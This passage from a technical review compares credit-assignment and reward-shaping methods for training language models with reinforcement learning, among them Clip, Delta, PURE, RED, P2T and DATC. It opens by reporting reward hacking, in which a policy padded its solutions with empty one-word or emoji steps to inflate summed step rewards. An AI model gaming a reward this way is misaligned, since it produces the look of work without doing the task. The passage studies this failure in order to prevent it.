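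When the researchers added these scores to the reward at every step, the policy began to write many short steps with no content, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146. The reward model gave the worst steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing", but these were still positive, so each such step increased the total reward.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.12 earns −0.68, so extra steps cannot raise the total. "Delta" gives a step its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of the differences above. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer.

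If a final step follows the three that score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the Delta rewards are −0.2, −0.2, 0.9 and 0. The first two rewards are negative even though the scores rise, but policy training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on. These sums are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0, so each step except the last is credited with its own score, plus the reward for the answer. A baseline then subtracts the average score of the steps that the policy could have generated instead. If the scores are coherent under the current policy, that average equals the previous score, and the result is the ordinary forward difference for that step alone.

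The researchers describe Delta as bounding the objective, because the rewards for a whole solution add up to the first step's score plus the reward for correctness. But the training pushes each step towards a high score of its own, which is not quite the same as maximising that total. The two differ because the reward at one step depends on the text of the next, and the update for the next step ignores this dependence.

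The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, first when the model always writes its most probable token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Answer check only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
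| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse. It is less clear whether the step scores then added useful information, since each accuracy figure, measured on 5,000 problems, has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding step scores with both remedies changed the first kind of accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points and the second by +0.4 to +1.8. The second kind improved for all six models, which is some evidence of a small benefit. The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because the program already checked whether the answer was right.

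Penalising each step was not a reliable alternative. When the researchers added nonsense steps to a correct solution, or repeated a step in the middle, the altered solution still received a higher reward than the original despite the penalty. TDRM's mixed reward avoids the problem more simply by using its learned score only once per solution.

### Minimum scores and progress under another policy

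*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so the three-step solution is worth 0.5 with or without the empty steps. This method, PURE, did better than an ordinary process reward model in the earlier comparison of policies trained without an answer check.

The minimum suits scores that grade whether each step is correct. It suits values less well, because it stays low after a mistake even if a later step corrects it. For example, if a solution scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 because its third step corrects the second, the minimum is 0.1, although success is now likely. The differences are +0.1, −0.4 and +0.8, which penalise the mistake and reward the correction.

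Setlur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for measuring how much a step changes the value under a separate policy. A weak policy may solve a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, and 2 per cent after the key insight, so the reward for that step is only 0.01. A stronger policy might go from 30 to 60 per cent, which gives the same step a reward of 0.30. A policy that could solve the problem from any starting point would show no change, so the separate policy must be neither too weak nor too strong.

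The choice of policy used to define the values matters only when training credits each step with its own progress. Replacing the final reward with summed differences in value leaves the average update unchanged, whichever policy is used. Progress measured under a stronger policy can mislead training, for example by rewarding the start of a clever method that the policy in training cannot finish. A coherent reward model trained on other models' responses has the same weakness.

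### Spreading the final score over the tokens

Reward redistribution applies differences to an ordinary preference-trained reward model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *RED*, read a score at every token from the reward model's existing output layer, without retraining it or fitting a new one. A token's reward is the score after it minus the score before it. The method can also mix these rewards with the usual one at the end:

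β_c × (difference at this token) + (1 − β_c) × (final score, at the last token only)

At β_c = 1, the differences replace the final reward completely, which usually worked well. For any β_c, the total reward is the final score minus β_c times the prompt's score, so the best policy does not change.

The researchers trained policies with PPO on question answering and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO using the redistributed rewards. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, and the verdicts not shown in the table were ties.

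| Task and base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 wins / losses (%), PPO | GPT-4 wins / losses (%), RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
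| Summaries, LLaMA 3 8B | 1.88 | 1.99 | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 1.67 | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

The reward score rose in every row, though only from 0.218 to 0.222 for LLaMA's summaries. In GPT-4's verdicts, wins minus losses improved by 37, 18 and 13 points in three rows and changed by less than 3 points in the others. On questions, the two newer models both won and lost more often with RED.

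### How noisy differences can still help

These gains are surprising, because ordinary reward models rank half-finished responses almost at random and their scores jump from token to token. With λ = 1, an erratic prefix score is only a noisy baseline, which partly explains the gains.

With λ below 1, errors do enter the average update, but with small weights. Let Φ_t be the reward model's score before a given token. Far from the end of a response, the weighted sum of the differences from that token on is

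(1 − λ)(Φ_{t+1} + λΦ_{t+2} + λ²Φ_{t+3} + …) − Φ_t

The token cannot affect Φ_t. The rest of its advantage is a weighted average of the scores that follow. At λ = 0.95, the score immediately after the token has a weight of 0.05, so a spurious jump of 3 points there changes the token's advantage by 0.15. If the errors at different tokens are independent, averaging reduces their variance by a factor of 39. It preserves any real signal that lasts for several tokens, and ordinary reward models seem to provide some such signal at the ends of sentences.

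Li and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the true advantages unchanged. Redistribution would therefore make no difference with an exact critic, so the benefit must come from training with an inexact one. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to giving the learner different starting values, and even rough scores may be a better start than none.

The researchers also tested how accurate the token rewards need to be. They added random noise to each one, with the same standard deviation as the rewards in that response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat ordinary PPO. But this test is easier than dealing with a reward model's actual errors, because fresh random noise averages out over many samples, while a reward model repeats the same error on similar text.

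Keeping the total fixed does not guarantee good training. An earlier method, ABC, divides the final score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each token. On the question-answering task with LLaMA 7B, ABC had a reward score of −0.43, far below ordinary PPO's 1.46.

### Token credit from gradients

Two methods from 2026 estimate a token's importance without scoring the text before and after it. They use the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to its input, which indicates how the score would change if each token's representation changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token.

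The first, P2T, starts from a process reward model's score for each step. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. For each token, they estimate how much the step's score would change if an uninformative padding token took its place. A token's share w of the step's total influence then determines its reward:

(step score) × (1 + 0.5w)

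P2T adds this reward to the GRPO advantage for that token only. It does not sum the rewards of later steps, so padding cannot accumulate reward as it did in the experiments with summed scores.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0 per cent with GRPO, 50.6 with the step scores added and 53.8 with the full method. The last gain is large for such a small change to the rewards. In a 100-token step, the average token's reward rises by 0.5 per cent, and a token with a fifth of the influence gets 10 per cent more. The result also depends on the replacement token. With an end-of-turn marker instead of padding, accuracy was 50.3 per cent, no better than with the step scores alone. A run with the same shares assigned to random tokens would test whether the attribution matters.

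Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did include such a control in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. Their method, DATC, multiplies the GRPO advantage at each token by a weight between 0.25 and 4, and the weights average 1 over the response. Each weight depends on whether making the sampled token more probable should raise the final score.

For each possible token b, let p(b) be its probability and C(b) its estimated effect on the score, relative to the policy's average token. Apart from a scaling factor, the credit for the sampled token a is

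d = p(a)C(a) − Σ p(b)²C(b)

Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.6 and an effect of +1, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.4 and an effect of −1.5. The credit is 0.48 if the policy sampled "No" and −0.72 if it sampled "Yes". Tokens with high credit get more of the reinforcement when the response has a positive advantage, and tokens with low credit get more of the suppression when it has a negative advantage.

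DATC had higher average scores than GRPO with two Qwen and two Llama policies, and used 6 to 9 per cent more GPU time. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of a reference model, the win rate rose by 0.9 to 12.2 points.

### Sentences and stopping points

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that people judge claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy score for a whole response among single tokens amplifies the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with alternative versions and measures how the reward model's score changes, always scoring the complete response. A rule from bargaining theory prevents one sentence from receiving nearly all the credit. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

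In tests with a Gemma policy, GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's responses in 53 per cent of cases and those of ordinary PPO in 36.5 per cent. Versions with only one of the two stages partly support the argument. Token-level credit alone was more prone to instability early in training when the learning rate was high, but it ended with a higher reward than sentence-level credit alone. In GPT-4o-mini's judgements, it lost to the full method by 7 points, while sentence-level credit alone lost by 19. The rough noise estimate above suggests that for TCRM, too, changes over a whole sentence are more reliable than changes at one token.

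Martingale GRPO, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed for robots in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, only determines when penalties should stop. If a robot drops a hammer, tries to pick it up and runs out of time, GRPO penalises the attempts to recover as much as the drop. The researchers treat the chance of success as a martingale, whose expected change after an action is that action's advantage. Once the chance reaches zero, no later action can change it. Penalties after that point average zero, so removing them reduces noise without changing the expected update.

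Recognising a hopeless situation is easier than estimating the exact chance of success at every step. In practice, a vision-language model reviews the video of each failed attempt, finds the last error without a visible recovery, and removes the penalties after it. The guarantee no longer strictly holds, because the model has access to how the attempt ended. For example, if recovery works 30 per cent of the time, successful recoveries still earn credit while many failed ones go unpunished, so trying to recover looks better than it is. Even so, the method had a higher average success rate than ordinary GRPO over seven simulated tasks.

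### Comparing the methods directly

Hu and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-14B model with GRPO, P2T, RED and DATC, using an ordinary reward model. For the last column, seven people chose the best of the four methods' responses to each of 120 prompts.

| Method | Reward score | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Arena-Hard wins (%) | Best of four, human vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 7.0 | 3.2 | – |
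| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 16.7 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2 | 22.3 | 3.3 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6 | 39.3 | 65.0 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6 | 27.0 | – |

RED did much worse than GRPO here, although it had improved PPO in the original RED experiments. GRPO has no critic, and Hu and colleagues do not specify how they turned the score differences into advantages. If they credited each token with its own difference, the reward model's erratic jumps entered the updates without averaging. That would explain the poor result and suggest a need for coherent scores, but a poor adaptation of RED to GRPO would also explain it. Repeating the run with a TCRM in place of the ordinary reward model would separate the two explanations.

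DATC outperformed its shuffled version, which is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. DATC needs only the final score and its gradient, so token credit can evidently help without coherent prefix scores. P2T's advantage over GRPO disappeared in this test, perhaps because a general preference model lacks the information about individual steps that P2T used in mathematics.

The gradient methods also estimate the effect of changing one token while the rest of the text stays the same, which is different from an advantage. Changing "No" to "Yes" in "No, it is 7 × 13" gives a response that contradicts itself, whereas a policy that had started with "Yes" would have continued differently. Zhang (2026) makes the general point in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that the definition of credit includes the replacement action and the policy that continues from it.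 Zhang argues that critics and process reward models are only proxies until researchers check them against real continuations or interventions.

Coherent differences can also reinforce some tokens in a response while suppressing others. DATC's weights are always positive, so they push every token in the same direction as the whole response. In "No, it is 3 × 31", the true advantages are +1.2 for the opening and −3 for the wrong multiplication. DATC can suppress "No" less than the multiplication, but it cannot reinforce "No" while suppressing the multiplication.
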